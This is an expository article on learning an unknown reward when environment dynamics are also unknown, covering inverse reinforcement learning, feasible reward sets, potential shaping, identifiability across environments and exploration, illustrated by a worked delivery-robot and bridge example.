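# Learning an unknown reward when the dynamics are also unknown: exploration compared with planning in an approximate model

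## The problem of two unknowns: the reward and the effects of actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot learns to act by trial and error. A numerical score, the reward, measures how well it is doing. The agent needs to know how good each outcome is and which outcomes its actions bring about. Much of the theory assumes that the reward is given in advance and that the agent has to learn only the effects of its actions. Outside games, an agent often knows neither. For example, nobody has written down everything a family wants from a household robot, and a robot new to the house does not know which shelf can support a stack of plates.

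The two unknowns make each other worse. People reveal what they want largely through their choices, and they choose based on what they expect to happen, so an agent that misjudges the likely results of a choice will misread what the person wanted. The agent can learn more by acting and observing the results, but this risks irreversible damage. Or it can predict results with an imperfect model and learn the reward from people's judgements, demonstrations or advice.

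### Markov decision processes

Nearly all the work on this problem uses the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version. At each step the agent observes a state s (the position of a vehicle, the condition of a patient) and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics, or transition model. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

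The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a robot that receives a reward of 1 on every trip forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter for the value. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

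An agent that knows both the reward and the dynamics does not have to try anything out. It can compute the best policy, a task that goes by the name of planning. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts from any guess at Q and applies the right-hand side again and again. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 some 44 passes bring it down to one per cent of where it began.

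Both unknowns appear in that equation, and an error in either one makes Q inaccurate. Chen and colleagues show that if the agent has the correct dynamics but its reward is wrong by at most ε everywhere, its estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most ε/(1−γ). With an effective horizon of 100 steps, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1.

### A road, a bridge and two parcels

Suppose a delivery robot at a depot can either take the road and deliver parcel A, worth 1, or try to cross a bridge and deliver parcel B, worth R. It crosses the bridge successfully with probability p and otherwise falls into the river. Let p = 0.2 and R = 4. For a single trip with no penalty for losing the robot, the bridge has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, slightly less than the road's value of 1. A person who knows p and R would therefore always choose the road. The robot knows its two options but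 doesn't know p or R.

R is part of the reward function, and p is part of the dynamics. If the robot assumes that the choice reflects only preference, it will conclude that people value parcel B less than parcel A, when they value it four times as much. This example is similar to, but simpler than, the motivating example in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), where an agent has four paths to four objects and an expert recommends a path. The expert may want the treasure more than the carrot but still advise against going for it because it is very hard to reach.

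The bridge looks even worse over many trips, because a robot that falls into the river makes no more deliveries. Such a fall is a catastrophe, meaning an outcome after which the agent can no longer achieve the value it could have had.

### One unknown or two

If the robot knows the true p and only R is hidden, the person's preference for the road implies that 0.2 × R is at most 1, so R is at most 5. This bound is loose, but it still narrows the possible rewards. This is the classical setting of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to pursue it. Lindner and colleagues note that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the agent knows the dynamics.

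If the robot instead knows that R = 4 but doesn't know p, it could estimate p by crossing the bridge repeatedly and counting the results, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues work in this setting. They assume the reward is fully known from the start, though they add that this assumption can often be relaxed. The robot could also infer from the person's choice that 4p is at most 1, so p is at most 0.25. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work that used a known reward in a similar way to estimate the dynamics more accurately.

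When both p and R are unknown, the person's choice bounds only their product, pR. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, proposed two algorithms for this case. In their experiments, these performed nearly as well as methods that were given the dynamics, and sometimes better. But Herman and colleagues point out that demonstrations mostly show good behaviour in good states, so they are a poor sample of the environment's dynamics. The person in the example never steps onto the bridge, so even a thousand demonstrations would include no crossings to estimate p from.

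Herman and colleagues also point out that an expert acts on a belief about the dynamics, which may be false. Their formulation therefore has three unknowns to estimate: the reward, the real dynamics and the expert's belief about the dynamics. The parcel example leaves out the third by giving the person the true numbers, which real people may not have.

### Learning with a model and without one

An agent that does not know the dynamics can learn in two ways. In model-based reinforcement learning, it estimates the dynamics from data and then plans as if the estimate were right. This estimate is called the agent's world model. The simplest way to form it is by counting, so after ten crossings and two deliveries the agent estimates p as 0.2. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its value estimates or its policy directly from the rewards it receives, without estimating the dynamics.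 Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps a running estimate of Q for each state and action.

Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods can reach the best possible accuracy for a given amount of data, but use more memory and computation. More important here, they mention that an agent can reuse a model for new tasks without further interaction. A Q-estimate combines what the bridge does with what the parcel is worth, so if the robot later revises its estimate of R, it has to revise Q as well. A world model keeps p separate from R, so the robot can use a new guess at the reward and plan again.

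*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a model from the real world by reversibility. A model gives the agent reversible access to the dynamics, which means the agent can return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action. Access to the real world is irreversible, because the agent has to continue from wherever its last action left it. This matters in practice when an action can have serious consequences, such as leaving a robot at the bottom of a river.

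What the agent can learn also depends on how it gets its data. Some theory assumes a simulator that the agent can query at any state and action. An online agent must reach a state before it can collect data there. An offline agent has only a fixed log of past behaviour.

### Evidence about the reward

Rewards reach an agent through several channels, and they make different demands on it.

| Evidence | What the person does | What the agent must do | Where the dynamics come in |
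|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | Nothing, or supplies the score | Bring about the outcome, and sometimes pay to see the score | They settle which outcomes the agent can reach |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task | Watch, and work out why the person acted so | The agent needs them to explain the choice |
| Labels and comparisons | Judges behaviour | Produce behaviour to show, real or imagined | Not needed to interpret a verdict on finished behaviour |
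| Advice | Recommends an action | Reach a situation, or describe one, and ask | The agent needs them to explain the recommendation |

Textbook MDPs assume that the agent always sees its reward, but in practice it may receive a reward without seeing it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to turn on monitoring. Monitoring lets the agent see its rewards but incurs a penalty, and the agent receives the same rewards whether or not monitoring is on. The best policy is therefore never to press the button, but an agent that never presses it learns nothing about its rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the problem to include rewards the agent can never see.

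The other channels rely on people, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats them all as choices. A person picks an option c with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of the behaviour that c stands for), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 1, a person choosing between a delivered parcel B, worth 4, and a delivered parcel A, worth 1, would pick B about 95 times in 100. Choosing between the bridge, worth 0.8, and the road, worth 1, the same person would take the road only about 55 times in 100. A person who always takes the road has a very large β.

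The account also covers behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. When someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues assume that the person preferred what the robot had done so far, followed by nothing, to what it was about to do. The account's weakness is that it depends on knowing which options the person had. A comparison has two known options, but in a demonstration the agent has to assume what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption leads it to infer the wrong reward.

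The last column of the table rests on a distinction that Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make explicit in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of feedback, they write down which reward functions remain possible. After a comparison of two finished trajectories (sequences of states and actions), these are the functions that give the preferred trajectory at least as high a total reward, and this set does not depend on the dynamics. After a demonstration by an optimal expert, they are the functions under which no other policy would have done better. This set does depend on the dynamics, because they determine what other policies would have achieved. For example, the answer to "Would you rather have parcel B delivered, or parcel A?" shows that R is at least 1, whatever p may be, while the answer to "Would you take the bridge or the road?" gives information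 only about pR.

### Exploration and planning

Exploration means taking real actions to learn from their results. The robot crosses the bridge, finds out whether it holds and, if it arrives, learns what the parcel was worth. Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results in a world model. The robot simulates the crossing and asks a person about the predicted result, because the model of the bridge does not include the parcel's value. Exploration can destroy robots, while planning requires human attention and is vulnerable to model exploitation, in which the planner prefers a policy that is better than an alternative in its world model but worse under the real dynamics.

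No working system relies on planning alone, because the model has to come from some data. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) start with the dynamics, the reward and the unsafe states all unknown. Users label imagined behaviour, so the agent can learn which states are dangerous without visiting them. But the world model was itself learned from trajectories that random policies produced in the training environment. A delivery robot that picks its route at random takes the bridge half the time and ends up in the river on 40 per cent of its first trips. Reddy and colleagues say that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random data. That would keep the robot out of the river, but the model would then contain no evidence about the bridge.

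Exploration can also involve planning. Lindner and colleagues have their agent explore in rounds. Before each round, it uses its current estimates of the dynamics and the expert's policy to plan where to go next to learn the most about the reward. The two approaches differ in whether the agent makes its informative mistakes in the world or in the model, and a real system can divide those mistakes between the two in any proportion.

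### What would count as learning the reward

"Learning the true reward" can mean three things, and evidence that is ample for one can be useless for another.

The most demanding goal is to recover the exact reward function, which in the example means finding that R = 4. Choices alone are generally not enough to do this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which policies are optimal.

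A more modest aim is to estimate a set of candidate reward functions. When the data are demonstrations, this set is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's observed behaviour would be optimal. Lindner and colleagues require every truly feasible function to be close to some function in the estimated set, and every function in the estimated set to be close to some truly feasible one. They measure closeness by how well the resulting policies perform.

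The agent may instead need to know only enough to act well. According to Skalse and colleagues, the data suffice for this if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result in the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli measure the largest loss of value in that use under any reward function consistent with the data. Both criteria depend heavily on the intended use. A robot that copies the person and takes the road loses nothing as long as the bridge stays as it is. If engineers repair the bridge so that p rises to 0.9, the crossing is worth 3.6, and a robot that has learned only to take the road loses 2.6 on every trip.

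Each of these causes harm, which can be measured in catastrophes or as regret, the value an agent loses over its lifetime compared with a reference policy. At p = 0.2, an agent using trial and error loses four robots on average before it first sees parcel B delivered. They also take human time. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models (learned predictors of the reward people would assign) on sets of 10,000 labelled items for simulated tasks such as walking and driving. A program generated the labels, but a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 28 hours to label one set.

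All of this assumes that a true reward exists. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that there may often be none, especially where people judge by taste and contradict themselves. The parcel example stipulates a true reward, so a method can be tested against it. The test would fix in advance how many real crossings the robot may make and how many questions it may ask the person. It would then check whether the robot's estimate of R is close to 4, whether its candidate values include 4 and exclude those the evidence rules out, and how much value its choices lose on the present bridge and on a repaired one.

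## What observed behaviour reveals about the reward when the dynamics are unknown

What we can infer about parcel B from the person's choice of the road depends on how safe the bridge is. The feasible reward set contains the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, and an explicit formula for this set shows exactly how it depends on the dynamics.

### The feasible reward set

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) traces the idea of a set of rewards compatible with the observed behaviour to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 described the set implicitly, as the solutions of a linear feasibility problem. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) gave an explicit formula for the set, and Lindner and colleagues extended it to tasks with a fixed number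 of steps.

The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let V(s) be the value of the expert's policy from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and then following the expert:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Write A(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a) for what the expert would lose by taking a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when this loss is zero for every action the expert takes and zero or more for every action the expert avoids. Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

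r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a),

where A(s, a) = 0 for the actions the expert takes. The formula also works in reverse. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any loss of zero or more for each avoided action, and the result is a feasible reward function. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus before the expected next value. Their own proof starts from Q minus that value, so the sign should be a minus, and the 2023 paper restates it that way.)

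For a single undiscounted trip in the parcel example, the far bank is worth R, the river is worth 0, and the depot is worth 1 because the person takes the road. Stepping onto the bridge earns no reward in itself, so the formula becomes 0 = 1 − pR − A. The loss A is therefore 1 − pR. It cannot be negative, so pR is at most 1.

Even a perfect expert's demonstrations reveal little about the reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, the formula leaves 20 values of V and 80 losses to choose, which is also 100 numbers. The demonstrations therefore impose inequalities on the reward but never fix any part of it. A reward function that gives the same number everywhere is always in the set, since it makes every policy optimal.

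*Reward Compatibility* (2025) raises two practical objections to the feasible set. The set contains infinitely many functions, so no algorithm can list them, and learning it efficiently requires knowing which actions the expert would take in every state. For one class of large problems, the paper proves that any algorithm with an accuracy guarantee must query the expert at least as many times as there are states. It also criticises the set for treating all excluded rewards alike, however badly they fit. At p = 0.2, R = 5.01 and R = 50 both lie outside the set, but a person who took the road would have given up 0.002 if R = 5.01 and 9 if R = 50. The paper proposes grading rewards by how badly they fit the expert's behaviour.

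### Potential shaping

The free choice of V corresponds to a change of reward called potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the expected change in potential to the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential added to the reward at one step is subtracted at the next. The value of every policy from state s therefore drops by the same amount, Φ(s), and the ranking of policies does not change. As a result, no demonstration in this environment can distinguish r from r′.

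The formula contains the dynamics, so the two rewards may no longer be equivalent when the dynamics change. If a bridge holds nine times in ten, R = 4, and the potential is 4 on the far bank and 0 in every other state, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for stepping onto the bridge and 0 for delivering the parcel. Crossing this bridge has an expected return of 3.6 under either reward. On the bridge with p = 0.2, the same shaped reward still gives 3.6 for stepping on, but the expected return under the original reward is only 0.8. A robot that maximises the shaped reward will choose this bridge over the road and end up in the river on four trips out of five.

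This would not happen if the bonus depended on the state the robot actually reached, because the bonus would then cancel under any dynamics. The problem arises from averaging the bonus over next states, and any reward written as r(s, a) already includes that averaging.

### How errors in the policy and the dynamics reach the reward

A robot that has to learn both the expert's policy and the dynamics will put estimates of them, π̂ and P̂, into the formula. Lindner and colleagues ask how far this can move the answer. Take a truly feasible reward r, keep its V and A, and build r̂ from the estimates. Subtracting one from the other gives

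|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ A(s, a) × m(s, a) + γ Σ |V(s′)| × |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|,

where m(s, a) is 1 if the expert takes the action and the estimated policy never does, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. The first term is the error from the policy estimate and the second is the error from the dynamics estimate.

Suppose the robot has the policy right but believes p = 0.9 when the true value is 0.2. The far bank is worth 4, so the second term is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The reward that produces this error still values parcel B at 4 but adds a penalty of 2.8 for stepping onto the bridge, so the robot explains the person's caution as a dislike of bridges.

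Lindner and colleagues use the difference in probabilities, |π − π̂|, where the bound above has m. Their bound can fail when the estimated policy gives some probability to an action that the expert never takes. For example, suppose an expert choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 always takes the better one. If the estimated policy takes the worse action 10 per cent of the time, it can only be optimal if both actions are equally good. The nearest such reward gives each action 0.5, an error of 0.5, but the bound with probabilities allows only 0.1. Metelli and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, use m and point out that an optimal expert gives positive probability only to optimal actions.

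Taken literally, this makes the inference very sensitive to mistakes. A person who accidentally takes the bridge once in a thousand trips appears exactly indifferent, which implies pR = 1, so R = 5 when p = 0.2. Most practical methods avoid this problem by assuming the expert chooses noisily.

The 2023 paper also bounds the distance between the whole true set and the whole estimated set. For rewards between −1 and 1, the distance is at most 2ρ/(1+ρ). To calculate ρ, the policy mismatch is added to the total error in the next-state probabilities, and the sum is multiplied by the number of remaining steps; ρ is the largest such product over all states, actions and steps. If the bridge is treated as a two-step task, estimating p as 0.21 instead of 0.2 gives ρ = 0.04 and a distance of at most 0.08. Estimating it as 0.9 gives a bound of 1.47, which is weak because no two rewards in that range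 differ by more than 2.

This smooth behaviour disappears when the designer restricts the reward functions, as many methods do. In one of the paper's examples, the reward may depend only on the state, and each action leads to either a good state or a bad one. The expert chooses an action that reaches the good state with probability, say, 0.501 over one that reaches it with probability 0.5. If the robot estimates the first probability as 0.499, it must infer that the good state is no better than the bad one. An error of 0.002 in the dynamics thus changes the inferred reward by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a smaller error has the same effect if the estimate is still below one half. Similar jumps occur when the reward must be the same at every step. If the expert's action must beat the others by a fixed margin, the estimated set of rewards can be empty.

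The unrestricted reward function could account for the error with a small penalty on the action, but a state-only reward can account for it only by changing the values it assigns to states. Designers hope to carry those values over to new settings.

### A wrong model that fits the expert perfectly

The same thing happens at the bridge if the robot assumes that only deliveries count. Suppose two robots watch the person take the road. The accurate robot believes p = 0.2, and the optimistic robot believes p = 0.9. Both start by treating every value of R from 0 to 5 as equally likely.

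| | Accurate robot | Optimistic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Believed p | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| What the person's choice implies | R is at most 5 | R is at most 1.11 |
| Average of the remaining values | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Choice on the present bridge | Road | Road |
| Choice once the bridge always holds | Bridge | Road |
| Loss per trip after the repair | 0 | 3 |

The true value is 4, which the optimistic robot has excluded. The accurate robot has learned nothing from the person, because its prior already stopped at 5, but here that is much better than learning something false. After the repair, the accurate robot compares 2.5 with 1 and crosses. The optimistic robot compares 0.56 with 1 and stays on the road, forgoing 4 − 1 = 3 on every trip. The repair hardly changed anything for that robot, because it already thought the bridge was nearly safe.

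Before the repair, an observer could not have told the two robots apart. This holds in general because of how the feasible set is defined. If the robot infers a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal in its world model, planning in that model gives back the expert's policy or another that is equally good in that model. The error in the dynamics affects both inference and planning, and the two effects cancel. The robot will therefore perform well when tested on the task it learned from, however wrong its model is.

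Updating the model can also break the cancellation. Suppose a pessimistic robot believes p = 0.05 and considers values of R up to 20. The person's choice of the road rules out none of these, so the robot's average estimate is 10. It then collects better data and corrects p to 0.2, but keeps the reward it has already learned. The crossing now looks worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the robot leaves the road and has a four in five chance of being lost. The more accurate model has made its behaviour worse. The robot can avoid this by storing the demonstrations and inferring the reward again whenever the model changes.

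### Watching the same expert under different dynamics

If the person also faces bridges with other values of p, each choice shows whether R is above or below a different threshold. A person who knows that R = 4 will take the road at p = 0.24, which implies that R is at most 4.17, and the bridge at p = 0.26, which implies that R is at least 3.85. A few well-chosen bridges are therefore enough to estimate R closely.

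The theory of this effect mostly assumes the same noisy choice rule that Jeon and colleagues use, with Q as the expected reward. Researchers call this entropy regularisation, and 1/β the temperature. The formula for the reward then becomes

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V now includes a small bonus for randomness. The unknown losses A have gone, because the frequency of each action now shows how much worse it is. Only V is left, one number per state.

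At β = 1 and p = 0.2, the person takes the road about 55 per cent of the time. The log odds are 0.2, so the bridge must be worth 0.8. If stepping onto the bridge may itself give a reward t, then t + 0.2R = 0.8, which many pairs of t and R satisfy. At a second bridge with p = 0.4, the person crosses more often, and the frequencies imply t + 0.4R = 1.6. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.2R = 0.8, so R = 4 and t = 0.

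Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) studied the general case in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the expert's policy is known exactly, demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to an added constant. How much the dynamics differ matters a good deal once the policy has to be estimated from data. If the second bridge had p = 0.21, the same subtraction would leave 0.01R = 0.04, and an error of 0.02 in the estimated log-odds would change R by 2.

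*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) sets a goal closer to what a user needs. Under its definition, a learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if optimising it under any of them loses at most ε, measured by the expert's true reward. If we remove the noise from the example of the two robots above, the optimistic robot, with its estimate of 0.56, never crosses any bridge, so it loses 4p − 1 whenever p is above 0.25, and up to 3. The accurate robot's estimate of 2.5 is also far from 4, but it still transfers fairly well, because it causes mistakes only for bridges with p between 0.25 and 0.4, where the loss is at most 0.6.

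All of this requires the robot to know the dynamics under which the expert acted. Suppose it believes that every bridge is twice as safe as it really is. It then solves t + 0.4R = 0.8 and t + 0.8R = 1.6 and gets R = 2 and t = 0. This answer fits both sets of demonstrations perfectly, so the robot can't detect the mistake from them. Demonstrations under different dynamics make the reward less ambiguous, but they don't reveal an error that all the robot's models share.

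### Choosing which dynamics to show the expert

Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters which dynamics the expert faces next. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose them. Their approach is meant for settings where changing the environment costs much less than a skilled operator's time, such as a laboratory that can change the friction or mass of the objects a robot handles.

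The method measures the information in each environment by how much a small change in the reward would change the expert's best policy. Potential shaping doesn't change that policy, and neither does changing the reward in a state the expert cannot reach, so demonstrations in that environment provide no information about either change. In a warm-up phase, the learner cycles through the available environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the selection. It then repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most information in the directions where it has collected the least.

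Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward can be learned from the environments, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term that further demonstrations cannot reduce. In the parcel example, if every available bridge has p = 0.2, the robot can learn t + 0.2R to any precision and still not know what a crossing is worth at p = 1.

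In one group of experiments, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested what it had learned on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In the evenly diverse sets, all pairs of environments differed strongly, while the unevenly diverse sets mixed near-duplicates with environments unlike the rest.

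| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain in the evenly diverse sets came from using several environments, and clever selection added little. Selection added much more in the unevenly diverse sets, where taking the environments in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, a reward learned under the dynamics of a single environment carried over to new conditions worse than a copied policy did, even though better transfer is a common argument for learning a reward.

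The largest saving came in a second group of experiments with 100 small mazes, where active selection needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. This result is for the variant without the warm-up, which the proof does not cover. The two-phase version caught up with that variant after about 60 demonstrations. The selection rule often picked mazes with no solution, which can be informative. When walls block every goal and the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, and this shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

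The guarantees require a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, a finite set of known dynamics, and an expert with a known temperature. The last requirement matters more than it may seem. At β = 5 and p = 0.2, the person takes the road about 73 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 and no reward for stepping on the bridge will compute that a crossing is worth 0 and that R = 0, although R is actually 4. Villin and colleagues extend their results to experts who depart from the assumed model, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. The expert in their experiments was a program that followed the assumed model exactly, so the size of this error with real people is still unknown.

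### Learning the reward when nobody supplies the dynamics

Tossou and Dimitrakakis do not estimate the dynamics. Their first algorithm uses the transitions in the demonstrations instead. For each transition from one state-action pair to the next, the value of the first pair should equal, on average, its reward plus the discounted value of the second. Fitting this relation by least squares gives a fixed matrix, computed from the demonstrations, that relates the value function to the reward. The algorithm then finds the reward that makes the expert's choices most probable. With a flat prior, the objective has a single peak, so a standard optimiser can find it. Their second algorithm fits a value function directly to the expert's choices, without using a reward.

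They tested both algorithms on blackjack, on a 32 × 32 grid where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, and on tic-tac-toe. In blackjack the first algorithm did better than every competing method, even though those methods used the true dynamics. In tic-tac-toe the demonstrator played perfectly safe moves against a random opponent. Both algorithms learned policies that scored better than the demonstrator against random opponents and still never lost to an optimal one. Pure imitation would not be expected to produce this result, so the algorithms had learned something about the goal of winning.

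Knowledge of the dynamics may still be useful despite these results. Several competitors failed badly even with 10,000 demonstrations and the correct dynamics, and Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest that their own advantage may come from an easier optimisation problem. They also tested the algorithms on the same games that the demonstrations came from, where a wrong separation of reward and dynamics would not show up. In the parcel example, the least-squares step would have no crossing to work with, so its value for the bridge would come entirely from features the bridge shares with the road. The second algorithm would learn only the product pR.

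Herman and colleagues estimate the reward and the dynamics together. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the expert's actions, which depend on the reward and on the dynamics the expert expects, and the probabilities of the observed transitions, which depend on the real dynamics. Their method adjusts all the parameters at once by following the gradient of this product. The expert's choices then help to estimate the dynamics, because an action that the expert avoids probably leads somewhere bad. They report that joint estimation gave more accurate rewards and transition models than separate estimation from the same amount of data, in a synthetic problem and a transfer task.

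Joint estimation cannot do much for the person who always takes the road, because without any crossings, p = 0.2 with R = 4 fits as well as p = 0.8 with R = 1. A careless person's behaviour is more informative. At β = 1, that person would cross on about 45 of 100 trips and deliver about 9 parcels. We could then estimate p = 0.2 from the deliveries and pR = 0.8 from the share of crossings, which gives R = 4. However, about 36 robots would end up in the river during those trips.

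Joint estimation can help without such losses if the unknown parts share parameters with parts the expert does use. If the bridge behaves like planks that the person crosses elsewhere, those crossings are evidence about p. The inference then depends on the assumption that the bridge and the planks behave alike.

### Experts who are wrong about the dynamics

So far, the person in the parcel example has known the true p. Suppose instead that the person thinks the bridge is 90 per cent safe and therefore takes it. A robot that knows that p = 0.2, and assumes that the person knows it too, will conclude that R is at least 5, since nobody would otherwise accept such a risk. The robot's accurate world model makes it more confident in a false reward, and it will then send its own robots across the bridge.

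To interpret the choice correctly, the robot has to use the person's belief that p is 0.9. Under that belief, crossing implies only that R is at least 1.11. If R can be anything up to 5, the remaining values average about 3.06. But the robot should plan with the real p, which makes a crossing worth 0.61, so it takes the road and avoids the person's mistake.

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for estimating what a person believes about the dynamics. They treat apparently bad actions as nearly optimal under the person's own, possibly mistaken, model, which they learn by first observing the person on tasks where the goal is known. They tested the method in simulation and in a study with 12 participants. They used the estimated beliefs to infer preferences and to help people with control tasks, by replacing a person's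 command with the action that would have the effect the person expected.

In the parcel example, this would mean sending the person out for parcels with agreed values. Someone who crosses for a parcel worth 2, but not for one worth 1.05, believes that p lies between 0.5 and about 0.95. The robot can then use this range to interpret the choice about parcel B. This assumes that the belief stays the same between the two tasks, which is doubtful if the person learns from falling into the river. Varying the bridge did the reverse, using known dynamics to learn about an unknown reward.

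### Whether behaviour alone can separate values from mistakes

People can fail to get what they want because they hold false beliefs, but also because they forget, give in to habit or misjudge risks. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that these failings cannot be learned from behaviour together with the reward without further assumptions.

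We can model a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Suppose the person always uses the road and everyone knows that p = 0.2. If the person plans rationally, R is at most 5. If the person always picks the worst option, R is at least 5. If the person takes the road out of habit, R could be anything. The three explanations predict the same behaviour on this route, and each can be extended to predict the same behaviour everywhere, so neither more demonstrations nor perfect knowledge of the dynamics would distinguish them.

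Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner that prefers the simplest explanation of behaviour will favour the wrong ones. A planner that ignores the reward and just produces the observed behaviour takes hardly longer to describe than the behaviour itself. So does a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person did. A realistic account has to specify both the person's values and their particular biases, which probably takes longer. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, about what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply these.

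Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. He argued that similar reasoning would apply to physics, where one could also split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. His argument weakens the claim that the realistic account must be the more complex one, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. An absurd split of physics that makes the same predictions does no practical harm. But a robot takes the reward out of the pair and optimises it with a different planner, so an absurd split of human behaviour could lead it to do the opposite of what the person wants.

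In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan (2019) accepted that some assumption is necessary. They tried two weak ones: that the learner knows the true reward on some tasks, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness. Learning the planner sometimes gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only plan approximately, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it.

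## Exploring the environment to learn the reward

If a person always takes the road, the robot can infer only a bound on pR. By crossing the bridge repeatedly, the robot can estimate p, which turns the bound on pR into a bound on R. If it also sees its reward when it delivers parcel B, it learns R directly. The theory of how many crossings the robot needs starts from an easier problem, in which the agent sees every reward it receives.

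### Optimism about unknown states

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents the E3 ("explicit explore or exploit") algorithm. In an unknown state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes known once E3 has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be reliable. E3 builds a partial model from the known states and merges all other states into one. When it reaches a known state, it plans twice in this model, once for the highest return and once for the best chance of reaching the merged state within T steps.

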